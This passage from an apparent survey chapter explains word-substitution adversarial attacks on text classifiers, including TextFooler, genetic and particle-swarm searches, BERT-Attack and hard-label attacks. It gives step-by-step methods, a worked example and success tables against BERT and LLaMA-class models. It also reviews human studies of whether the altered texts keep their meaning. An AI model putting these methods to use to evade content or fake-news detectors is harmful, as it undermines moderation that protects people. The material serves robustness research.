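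Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip mainly to change characters. They attacked a network that sorts news stories from the AG News collection into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in one story switched the network's label from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. With a beam width of 10 and changes to at most 10% of the characters, the attack made the network misclassify more than 90% of the stories with at least 90% confidence.

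The attack did far worse when it swapped words than when it swapped characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a word swap only if the two words had a cosine similarity above 0.8 and were the same part of speech. They also excluded stop words (very common words such as "the") and other forms of the same word. Without such rules, the search could have turned "good" into "bad". Against a sentiment classifier, they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the sentences that the model had classified correctly. One changed "good" to "terrific" in a scornful remark that "enigma" was a good name for an obtuse film.

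### A genetic algorithm

An attacker with only black-box access has no gradients, but can still compare the model's scores for different texts. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, did this with a genetic algorithm. Its basic step changes one word:

1. Choose a word at random, favouring words that have many neighbours and skipping articles and prepositions.
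2. List its eight nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted vector space, leaving out any at a Euclidean distance of more than 0.5.
3. Keep the four that best fit the surrounding text, according to a language model.
4. Insert the one that gives the highest score for the label the attacker wants.

The algorithm applies this step to the original text 60 times to make a population of 60 changed texts. If the best of them gets the wanted label, the search stops. Otherwise, that text passes to the next generation, and the algorithm makes the other 59 members from pairs of parents, choosing higher-scoring texts as parents more often. A child takes each word at random from one parent or the other, and the algorithm then applies the same step to the child. If one parent has "horrific" for "terrible" and the other has "youngsters" for "kids", their child may have both changes.

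The search runs for at most 20 generations. It tests four substitutes for each of 60 texts in every generation, so a full run takes roughly 5,000 queries, each sending one text to the model.

Alzantot and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 IMDB film reviews that an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, had classified correctly. The attack could change at most 20% of the words in a review. It succeeded on 97% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Applying the basic step greedily, without a population, succeeded on only 52% and changed 19% of the words, so combining partial solutions helped a great deal.

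On SNLI, the attack's success rate was 70%. SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model predicts whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attack could change at most a quarter of the words in the second sentence, which has nine words on average, and could not change the first.

### Ranking the words first

It takes less computation to find out which words the model relies on and replace those first. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), a 2019 attack by Ren and colleagues, takes its substitutes from WordNet. As Yoo and colleagues describe it, PWWS calculates each word's importance by multiplying the change in the model's score when an unknown-word marker replaces the word by the largest change that any of its synonyms can produce. A word the model relies on heavily therefore ranks low if none of its synonyms changes the score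 much. The drawback is that PWWS has to test the synonyms of every word before it can choose which word to replace first.

TextFooler, the attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, ranks words by deleting them. Let $F_y(x)$ be the model's score for the correct label and $x \setminus w_i$ the text without word $w_i$. The importance of the word is

$$I_i = F_y(x) - F_y(x \setminus w_i).$$

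If the deletion changes the model's answer, TextFooler also adds the increase in the new label's score. It then drops the stop words and goes through the rest in order of importance. For each word, it does the following:

1. Take the 50 nearest words in the counter-fitted vectors, leaving out any with a cosine similarity below 0.7.
2. Keep those that are the same part of speech.
3. Insert each in turn, and keep those for which a sentence encoder gives the new text a similarity score above a threshold.
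4. If any of the remaining substitutes changes the model's answer, use the one whose text is most similar to the original, and stop. If none does, use the one that most lowers the score of the correct label, and go on to the next word.

Take the review "A dull film with a terrible script" and a classifier that gives "negative" a score of 0.94. The review and all the scores in this example are invented. Deleting each word gives:

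| Deleted word | Score for "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| terrible | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| dull | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| script | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| film | 0.93 | 0.01 |

TextFooler starts with "terrible". Suppose its neighbours are "dreadful", "horrific", "frightening" and "terribly". The part-of-speech check removes "terribly" because it is an adverb. The similarity threshold of 0.85 rules out "frightening", which scores 0.81, but "dreadful" and "horrific" pass. "Dreadful" lowers the score for "negative" to 0.90, and "horrific" lowers it to 0.68. Neither changes the answer, so TextFooler keeps "horrific", which lowers the score more, and moves on to "dull". The text is now "A dull film with a horrific script".

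| Substitute for "dull" | Similarity to current text | Similarity to original | Score for "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| boring | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| drab | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| muted | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| blunt | 0.78 | 0.74 | not tested |

Both "drab" and "muted" push the score below 0.5, so either would make the classifier label the review positive. TextFooler chooses "drab" because it keeps the text closer to the original, and returns "A drab film with a horrific script". This took 13 queries: one for the original, seven for deletions (TextFooler tests "a" and "with" before excluding them) and five for substitutes.

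The middle two columns differ because the text has already changed once. Jin and colleagues describe the method as comparing each new text with the original, but their pseudocode compares it with the current text, which allows the gradual drift in meaning that Jia and colleagues warned about. With a threshold of 0.85, "drab" passes the pseudocode's test because it scores 0.92 against the current text, but it would fail against the original, where it scores 0.84. TextFooler would have to use "boring" instead and go on to "script" if it compared each new text with the original.

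TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on MR, a set of short film reviews, from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed 16.7% of the words and used 166 queries on average. It reduced an LSTM's accuracy on IMDB from 89.8% to 0.3% and changed 5.1% of the words. The genetic algorithm had changed 14.7% of the words on the same dataset, so TextFooler appeared to be better as well as more efficient.

Jin and colleagues also tested how much the word ranking contributes by replacing the same share of words but choosing them at random. BERT's accuracy on MR then fell only to 68.3%, so the attack's success depends heavily on which words it replaces.

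Texts that fooled one model didn't always fool others. BERT correctly classified 87.9% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled the LSTM, close to its normal accuracy of 90.9%. An attacker who can't query the target might do better with sentence pairs. SNLI pairs that had fooled the ESIM network reduced the accuracy of another network, InferSent, from 84.3% to 49.4%.

### Substitutes from a masked language model

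The neighbours of a word in a vector space are the same in every sentence. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) used a masked language model so that the candidates depend on the context. Their attack also begins by ranking words, but it replaces each word with a mask symbol, whereas TextFooler deletes it. It then runs BERT once on the complete, unmasked text and takes the model's $K$ most likely words at each position as candidates.

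BERT-Attack needs an extra step for words that the tokeniser splits. A word in three pieces with ten predictions for each has $10^3 = 1{,}000$ possible replacements, which the attack ranks by the probability BERT assigns them. For sentiment tasks, it uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, but it has few other checks. The search works much like TextFooler's, going through the words in order and keeping the most damaging substitute for each.

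The table compares the two attacks on BERT classifiers by the accuracy that remains after each attack, the share of words changed and the average number of queries. The last dataset contains real and fake news articles averaging 885 words.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6%, 6.1% of words, 1,134 queries | 11.4%, 4.4% of words, 454 queries |
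| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5%, 22.0% of words, 357 queries | 10.6%, 15.4% of words, 213 queries |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3%, 11.7% of words, 4,403 queries | 15.5%, 1.1% of words, 1,558 queries |

BERT-Attack does better in every column, but it also searches a different neighbourhood. It can use words that TextFooler's vector space would not suggest, and it has no part-of-speech check. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some substitutes are opposites or unrelated words. In one of their examples, "Some rooms have balconies" became "Many rooms have balconies". This changes the meaning, so a model that compares pairs of sentences might be right to change its output.

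BAE, which Garg and Ramakrishnan published in the same year, also takes its candidates from BERT. It can insert words as well as replace them, so its neighbourhood includes texts longer than the original.

### Sememes and particle swarms

Zang and colleagues changed both parts of the attack, taking candidate words from HowNet and searching with particle swarm optimisation. This method varies several trial solutions separately, but moves each one towards good solutions that it or the others have found.

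Each of 60 "particles" is a version of the text that starts with one random substitution. The algorithm records the best version found by each particle and by the whole swarm, judged by the model's score for the attacker's target label. In each round, particles copy words from their own best version and from the swarm's best, and some also make a new random substitution. The search ends when the model assigns the target label to any version, or after 20 rounds.

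Every word position $d$ has a "velocity" $v_d$, which determines the chance of copying a word there. The update is

$$v_d \leftarrow \omega v_d + (1-\omega)\left[I(p_d, x_d) + I(s_d, x_d)\right],$$

where $x_d$ is the particle's current word, $p_d$ the word in its own best version and $s_d$ the word in the swarm's best. $I$ is 1 if its two words are the same and −1 if they differ. A higher velocity gives a higher chance of copying. As printed, the rule therefore makes a particle less likely to copy a word precisely where its text differs from the best ones. That is the reverse of how a swarm should behave, so the sign may be a misprint.

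Other settings shift the search from exploring to converging. The weight $\omega$ falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over the run. The chance of moving towards a particle's own best falls by the same amount, while the chance of moving towards the swarm's best rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Random substitutions become rarer as more of a text's words change, and stop once half differ from the original.

Zang and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified texts from each dataset and rejected any result with more than 25% of its words changed. SST-2 consists of film-review sentences with 17 words on average. Against BERT, the success rates were:

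| Attack | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm with vector neighbours | 87.5% | 66.2% | 44.3% |
| PWWS with WordNet synonyms | 73.0% | 64.6% | 52.7% |
| Particle swarm with HowNet substitutes | 98.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% |

The new attack succeeded every time against an LSTM on IMDB. But HowNet also has far more substitutes per word, so a weaker search might have done well with them too.

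### Search methods in the same neighbourhood

Yoo and colleagues separated the two effects. They used a simple greedy search to show how much the source of candidates matters, and also ran several other searches on the same three neighbourhoods, built from counter-fitted vectors, WordNet and HowNet. In all three, a substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word, each word could change only once, and the new text had to pass a similarity test with a threshold of 0.9. The table gives the success rates against BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

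| Search | Vector neighbours | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| Ranking by deletion, as in TextFooler | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| Ranking as in PWWS | 35.3% (259) | 58.2% (395) | 95.1% (1,300) |
| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
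| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

With vector neighbours, switching from deletion ranking to a particle swarm raised the success rate by 13.5 points and took over 100 times as many queries. Keeping deletion ranking but switching to HowNet raised the success rate by 58.2 points and took about twice as many queries. The neighbourhood mattered far more than the search, partly because Yoo and colleagues required a word similarity of at least 0.9 for the vector neighbours but not for the other two sources.

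The number of queries depends mainly on how often a search retests substitutes. Let the text have $W$ words with $T$ substitutes each. A greedy search tests every substitute at every position, about $WT$ texts, to choose a single change, then repeats this for the next change. Its number of queries grows with $W^2T$, and a beam of width $b$ multiplies this by $b$. A search that ranks the words first tests each word's substitutes only once, so its number of queries grows with $WT$. The difference is small for a single sentence but larger for longer texts such as Yelp reviews.

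Extra searching did make the changes smaller. On Yelp with vector neighbours, successful texts differed from the original in 3.2% of their words with beam search, 6.9% with deletion ranking and 8.2% with a random order. The random order could make these extra replacements because Yoo and colleagues let the attack continue until it succeeded or ran out of words. Jin and colleagues fixed the share of words that the attack could replace, which is why a random order did much worse in their test.

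The genetic algorithm performed poorly, using more queries than the beam search of width 8 in 11 of 15 comparisons and achieving a higher success rate in only one. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of one or two sentences, and ranking for longer texts when queries are limited.

On short texts, the searches often had similar success rates. With vector neighbours on SNLI, every method succeeded against BERT on between 18.3% and 20.1% of the sentence pairs. On MR, beam search, the genetic algorithm and the particle swarm all reached 21.8%. Because such different searches agree so closely, they have probably found nearly all the texts whose neighbourhood contains an error, so a stronger heuristic would find few more. A certificate or an exhaustive search could settle whether this is true.

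The search mattered more in the experiments of Zang and colleagues. When they attacked BERT on IMDB using WordNet synonyms, replacing the PWWS-style search with a particle swarm raised the success rate from 73.0% to 96.2%. Replacing vector neighbours with HowNet substitutes, while keeping the PWWS-style search, raised it from 62.5% to 80.5%. So a weak search can miss many errors in a long text, and how much the search matters depends on the texts and the constraints.

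### The same constraints for two attacks

Jin and colleagues' results suggested that TextFooler's search was better than the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues. To test this, Morris and colleagues ran both searches against BERT on 1,000 MR reviews, first with TextFooler's constraints and then with stricter ones. The stricter constraints required a similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new words, a similarity of at least 0.98 between the sentence encodings, and no new grammatical errors.

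| Constraints | TextFooler's greedy search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1%, 77 queries | 95.0%, 3,226 queries |
| Strict | 10.6%, 27 queries | 12.0%, 4,432 queries |

The genetic algorithm found more adversarial examples under both sets of constraints, so TextFooler's higher published success rate came from looser constraints. TextFooler's search took much less computation, and its success rate was only a few points lower than the genetic algorithm's, while stricter constraints lowered the success rates of both searches by about 80 points.

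Most of that loss came from the limit on word similarity. When Morris and colleagues removed this limit from the strict version of TextFooler, its success rate on MR rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing only the sentence-similarity limit gave 28.7%, and removing only the grammar check gave 11.6%. It is also unclear how large TextFooler's original neighbourhood was. Jin and colleagues put the minimum word similarity at 0.7, but Morris and colleagues give it as 0.5, so the 91.1% may come from a looser attack than the original.

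### Attacks that see only the label

The attacks described here since HotFlip all use the model's scores, which many commercial services don't reveal. A hard-label attack uses only the model's answer, so it can't measure whether a substitution that leaves the answer unchanged has brought it closer to success. Such attacks usually replace words at random until the answer changes, then try to make the text more like the original while keeping the wrong answer. Lowd and Meek's spam attack also started by finding texts on either side of the filter's boundary.

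Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, aim to do this with few queries. They argue that earlier attacks settle one position at a time and don't return to it, which can rule out good combinations. LBA moves at random among combinations instead. It proposes a new synonym at one of the positions changed at the start, and accepts or rejects the proposal before asking the model anything. For a current text $x_t$ and a proposed text $x'$, the acceptance rate is

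$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi(x')\, g(x_t \mid x')}{\pi(x_t)\, g(x' \mid x_t)}\right), \qquad \pi(x') = A(x')\, Q(x').$$

$A$ is higher for positions where changes have often produced a wrong answer earlier in the attack. $Q$ measures quality, with half its weight on changing few words and the rest on sentence similarity, grammar and fluency. The factor $g$ compares how similar the two texts are to the original. LBA compares $\alpha$ with a random number, so it sometimes accepts a proposal that looks worse, and it uses a query only when it accepts a proposal. After each success, it also tries to restore some original words.

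Guo and colleagues attacked a convolutional network, an LSTM, BERT, the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, and a small version of GPT-4o. None of these is among the leading models of 2026. With a limit of 50 queries per MR review, LBA and four other hard-label attacks each succeeded against BERT on 90.66% of reviews. The rates are identical because the attacks share the random first stage, which determines whether an attack succeeds. LBA changed fewer words, 14.0% compared with 21.6% for the next best attack. On IMDB, with 400 queries, the figures were 4.2% and 14.1%. Against the GPT-4o model on MR, they were 19.8% and 31.8%.

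With the same 50 queries on MR, TextFooler succeeded against BERT for only 13.7% of reviews, although it had access to the model's scores. Ranking the words of an average review takes about 20 of those queries. The hard-label attacks also search a looser neighbourhood, because they try to increase sentence similarity but set no minimum for it. The 90.66% success rate may therefore include texts that TextFooler's similarity threshold would have excluded.

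The same problem affects GAversary, the genetic attack in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026). It stores each member of the population as a list of substitutions and starts with up to five per text. To replace a word, it hides that word, uses the vectors of up to four words on either side to estimate what would fit the gap, and tests the nearest candidates on the model. Singh and colleagues set no limits on part of speech or sentence similarity.

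They attacked a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT on MR and AG News, and compared the results with those of BAE and A2T. A2T ranks words by their gradients and chooses substitutes using counter-fitted word vectors.

| Target and dataset | Clean accuracy | After A2T | After BAE | After GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MR | 76.8% | 44.3% | 27.6% | 5.8% |
| BERT, MR | 84.2% | 59.8% | 36.5% | 19.5% |
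| BERT, AG News | 95.1% | 82.9% | 81.6% | 73.2% |

GAversary lowered accuracy most in every case. On MR, it changed about 21% of the words, compared with 11% to 14% for the other two attacks, and in several texts it replaced "the" with "per", which a part-of-speech check would probably have rejected. Singh and colleagues did not test the three searches with the same candidates and constraints, so it is unclear from their results how much of GAversary's advantage comes from the genetic algorithm. In 2019, TextFooler reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on AG News to 12.5%, compared with 73.2% for GAversary, but with different candidates and constraints.

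## Whether word substitutions keep the meaning

Only human readers can determine whether a substitution has changed a text's true label, so several early papers on these attacks include small studies with people.

### What the designers asked

Alzantot and colleagues gave 20 volunteers 100 film reviews that their genetic attack had altered, and asked whether each was positive or negative. The answers matched the sentiment of the original review 92.3% of the time. The volunteers also compared 100 altered reviews with their originals, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average rating was 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues took this as a sign that the differences were small, although the middle of the scale is 2.5. They don't report how the volunteers labelled unaltered reviews. People sometimes misjudge those too, so it is unclear how many of the mismatches the attack caused.

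In the TextFooler study, two native English speakers with a university education judged 100 altered texts each from MR and SNLI. They gave the altered text the same label as the original in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. They rated the grammar of the MR reviews at 4.22 out of 5 before the attack and 4.01 after it. They also marked each altered text as similar to its original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average was 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. The study also reports some failures, such as changing "a kid is running" to "a girl is running", which changes the correct answer if the other sentence mentions only a kid.

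Two sentences can be similar without meaning the same thing. Changing "summer's day" to "winter's day" in Shakespeare's line replaces only one word, so many people would call the two versions similar. Morris and colleagues think that asking people to rate similarity makes attacks look better than they are. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, tend to give high ratings to sentences that share many words, whatever the sentences mean.

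Even when asked directly about meaning, people can give wrong answers. For *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues asked workers whether replacing one word with another preserves a sentence's meaning. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" does. The researchers then added a note explaining that it isn't enough for both words to fit the sentence.

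### Meaning, grammar and suspicion

Morris and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers each original passage next to its altered version, with the differences highlighted. The workers rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten workers judged each pair, and there were 100 pairs for every combination of attack and dataset.

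Morris and colleagues proposed accepting an altered text only if its average rating is at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's examples averaged only 3.28 and the genetic attack's only 2.70. The workers also disagreed with each other, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a" before a plural ("a grates, lanky flick"), which occurred 20 times in 3,115 original texts and 294 times in the altered versions.

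In another test, workers saw a mixture of original and altered MR reviews and guessed whether each was real or computer-altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They recognised 57% of TextFooler's reviews as altered and wrongly judged 19% of the originals to be altered.

The review in which "riveting" became "baffling" and "romantic ride" became "sappy motorbike" fails all of these criteria except perhaps grammar. BERT labelled the original positive and the altered version negative. Many readers might label them the same way, so this example is poor evidence of a fault in BERT.

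### A stricter TextFooler

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's filters until people accepted the results. These filters became the strict constraints in their comparison of search methods. They first asked workers about single pairs of words, and used the answers to set a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between the old and new words. With this limit, they made examples at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. At 0.98, workers agreed on average that the meaning was the same. This threshold can't be compared with TextFooler's because the two attacks use different sentence encoders. They checked grammar with LanguageTool.

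| Against BERT | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success rate, stricter version | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating, stricter version | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |

In their comparison of search methods, Morris and colleagues report a 91.1% success rate for TextFooler on MR. The altered texts became harder to spot, and workers correctly told real reviews from altered ones 58.8% of the time. On Yelp, the meaning rating was still slightly below 4.

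On three more datasets, as on MR, the limit on word similarity lowered the attack's success rate more than the other two filters did. The table gives the success rates when Morris and colleagues removed one filter at a time.

| Filter removed from the stricter version | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 7.2% |
| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 69.8% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 31.2% |
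| Grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 9.0% |

The attack without the limit on word similarity succeeded slightly more often on IMDB than the original TextFooler, even with the sentence threshold of 0.98 still in place. This result and Chiang and Lee's tests suggest that a sentence filter alone is a weak safeguard.

The ratings show that texts passing the stricter filters are mostly acceptable. They give no information about the texts the filters rejected, some of which may also have been valid.

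### Rating one substitution at a time

Hauser and colleagues extended the human evaluation to four attacks on BERT, using news items from AG News and short Yelp reviews. For each attack, workers judged 100 word pairs without context and another 100 substitutions in 11-word fragments. They used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate how much they agreed that the change preserves the meaning, with 5 meaning "somewhat agree". Ten workers rated each word pair and five rated each fragment.

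| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Rated above 5, in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS's ratings fell the most when workers saw the words in context. It takes synonyms from every sense of a word, so a pair such as "world" and "cosmos" may look fine alone but wrong in a news item. BAE had the strictest sentence-similarity threshold of the four attacks but still got the lowest ratings.

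An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues call the result valid only if every substitution is. Let $q$ be the share of substitutions that people accept and $p(i)$ the share of successful attacks that change exactly $i$ words. They estimate the share of valid attacks as

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i.$$

With TextFooler's $q$ of 0.24, a text has a 24% chance of keeping its meaning after one change, 5.8% after two and 1.4% after three. Averaging over the attacks' results gives about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE. This is the source of the often repeated claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

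That figure is an estimate, since nobody rated a complete altered text. The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think that this favours the attacks, because people are less likely to accept several changes together than each one alone. But acceptable substitutions may be concentrated in some texts. In the extreme case, 24% of texts would have only acceptable substitutions and the rest would have none, so 24% of the attacks would be valid instead of 4%.

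Their standard is also stricter than requiring the true label to stay the same. A news story about a football match is still about sport after a clumsy substitution, and changing one phrase in a review may not change its verdict.

### Texts that keep their label but not their meaning

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people about labels and meaning separately. They used more than 3,000 original and altered texts from three sets of film and business reviews. The altered texts came from nine attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Participants labelled texts as positive or negative and guessed whether a person had written them or a computer had altered them. They then compared other altered texts with the originals and rated whether the meaning was preserved, choosing no (1), somehow (2), almost (3) or yes (4).

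| Texts | Label matches the original's | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% | not applicable |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| Faster genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |

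Participants gave 28.1% of the altered texts and 11.2% of the unaltered texts a label that differed from the original one, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. Their labels for BAE's texts matched the original ones hardly more often than the 50% expected from random labels. For TextFooler, the difference from unaltered texts was not statistically significant.

TextFooler's examples mostly kept their sentiment, but participants found the meaning only partly preserved and found most of the texts suspicious. The examples would often be valid if only the label has to stay the same, but often not if the meaning has to stay the same or the style has to be natural.

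The survey also casts some doubt on automatic grammar checks. Participants thought the attacks had added errors to 40.6% of the texts, but LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%. A text that passes the checker in the stricter TextFooler may therefore still look ungrammatical to a reader.

The texts had at most 50 words and all concerned sentiment. Dyrmishi and colleagues also sampled evenly across different numbers of changed words, so the averages don't reflect the mix of texts each attack normally produces.

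### When people choose the words

If valid substitutions exist, people might be better than algorithms at finding them. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, with 43 crowdworkers and 170 IMDB reviews. The workers could replace single words but not add or delete any, and they saw how each change affected the score of a classifier based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The interface also highlighted the words that had the most influence on the classifier's output.

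The workers fooled the model on 86% of reviews when they could use any words, and on 48.8% when they had to preserve the meaning and grammar. A separate group then rated the sentiment of each altered review, usually with three or four people per review.

| Source of the substitutions | Success rate | Successes that kept the sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% |
| Genetic algorithm | 38.2% | 86% |
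| BAE | 43.0% | 82% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% |
| Particle swarm | 100% | 82% |

People did worse than every algorithm at keeping the sentiment, even though they were instructed to keep it. Of their attempts that failed to fool the model, 90% kept the sentiment, so many of their successes probably came from actually changing it. Their successful reviews did not differ significantly in naturalness from the algorithms'. People needed far fewer queries, an average of 10.9 compared with 515 for TextFooler, although this count leaves out the queries used to produce the highlighting.

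One review complained that famous actors had appeared in "one of the dullest movies" its writer had seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", and the model reclassified the review as positive. The raters still gave the altered review the most negative score possible, presumably because the rest of it made the writer's opinion clear. Hauser and colleagues' workers, who saw 11 words at a time, might well have rejected this substitution. Judged by its sentiment label, the altered review is a valid neighbour and the model was wrong.

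In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022), Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin measured the cosine similarity between the original and substituted words in reviews that had kept their sentiment. It averaged 0.53 for people's substitutions and 0.43 for TextFooler's. The stricter version of TextFooler requires a similarity of at least 0.9, which would exclude most of the substitutions people made in these reviews. Each review kept its sentiment as a whole, but this doesn't prove that every substitution preserved the meaning.

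The algorithms also used rarer words than people did. TextFooler's substitutes were typically about twelve times rarer than the words they replaced, while people's were less than twice as rare. Hauser and colleagues found the same tendency in AG News, where the words TextFooler replaced appeared a median of 736 times in the training data and their substitutes 18 times. An attack that works through rare words can still expose a real weakness, because a sentiment classifier should recognise both "annoying" and the much rarer "galling" as negative.

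### Was BERT robust all along?

Morris and colleagues concluded that models are fairly robust to current synonym attacks when every change has to preserve meaning and grammar. Hauser and colleagues state the same conclusion in their paper's title. On this view, the attacks had high success rates mainly because the neighbourhoods included many texts that changed the original's meaning or broke its grammar.

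Hauser and colleagues support this with a small correction that makes TextFooler compare every version of a text with the original instead of the previous version. With the thresholds unchanged, the success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. With a word threshold of 0.7 and a sentence threshold of 0.9, it fell to 11.6% on AG News and 25.2% on Yelp. These rates are much lower than the published ones, but BERT is still hard to call robust when the attack succeeds on a quarter of Yelp reviews.

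Strict filters may also discard valid examples. Hauser and colleagues themselves object that the thresholds chosen by Morris and colleagues exclude substitutions that people accepted. Morris and colleagues printed ten randomly chosen MR reviews. TextFooler fooled BERT on nine of them, and the stricter version of TextFooler fooled it on one. In one review, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film". Many readers would accept this change, but the stricter version found no adversarial example for that review.

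Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, measured how often attacks succeed when only examples that people judge to have kept their meaning are counted. Five annotators with native or near-native English compared original texts with altered versions that had fooled a RoBERTa classifier. They rated whether each pair had "similar meaning", ignoring typos and grammar, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Pairs with an average rating of at least 2.5 were accepted. Herel and colleagues then multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its examples that were accepted.

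| Dataset | TextFooler, original rate | TextFooler, corrected rate | Stricter version, original rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Hate speech tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% | 2.6% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 96.4% | 41.5% | 0.3% |
| Yelp | 90.5% | 7.2% | 0.3% |

All of these attacks used the Universal Sentence Encoder to measure similarity, and the corrected rates come from 100 pairs per dataset.

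These results partly support both sides. On Yelp, annotators rejected more than 90% of TextFooler's successes. On the film reviews they accepted over 40%, so the stricter filter, which yielded an example for only 0.3% of reviews, had excluded many texts that these annotators would have accepted. But the annotators were asked about similarity, a question that tends to get generous answers, and Morris and colleagues' workers might have accepted fewer.

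The sentence encoder is part of the problem, because it gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90. Herel and colleagues built another encoder from seven small classifiers trained on labelled texts, including film and Yelp reviews, and it gives the same pair 0.63. When TextFooler used this encoder as its filter, the corrected rate on film reviews rose from 41.5% to 61.4%. The new encoder had learned about sentiment from labelled data, much as a sentiment classifier does. This recalls Tramèr and colleagues' proof that a perfectly aligned distance would already be a classifier.

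None of these human studies can show that a model is robust, because people judged only the texts that an attack returned. TextFooler stops at the first text that fools the model. If readers reject that text, the same neighbourhood may still contain a valid one that also fools the model. A low corrected success rate therefore shows that the attack rarely finds valid adversarial texts, but it doesn't show that few exist.

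Much of the disagreement comes from using different standards. Hauser and colleagues estimate that only about 4% of TextFooler's successes preserve the meaning of every changed phrase. But the figures from Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues imply that TextFooler found a valid error for roughly nine in ten IMDB reviews if only the review's sentiment has to stay the same. An error counts against a classifier's robustness as long as the substitution keeps the true label, so for sentiment the evidence goes against the claim that these models were robust. It supports the narrower claim that they are fairly robust to close synonyms that match the original word's sense in context.

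The attacker's purpose also matters, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge. An abusive message, for example, can hurt its target even when the wording is odd. Dyrmishi and colleagues stress the opposite case, where the attacker has to convince a reader. They mention a fake news story that got past a detector after an attack inserted names such as "Donald Hobo", and argue that such a story would fool nobody. They conclude that researchers should state which attacker they have in mind and choose validity tests to suit.

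### Language models as writers and judges

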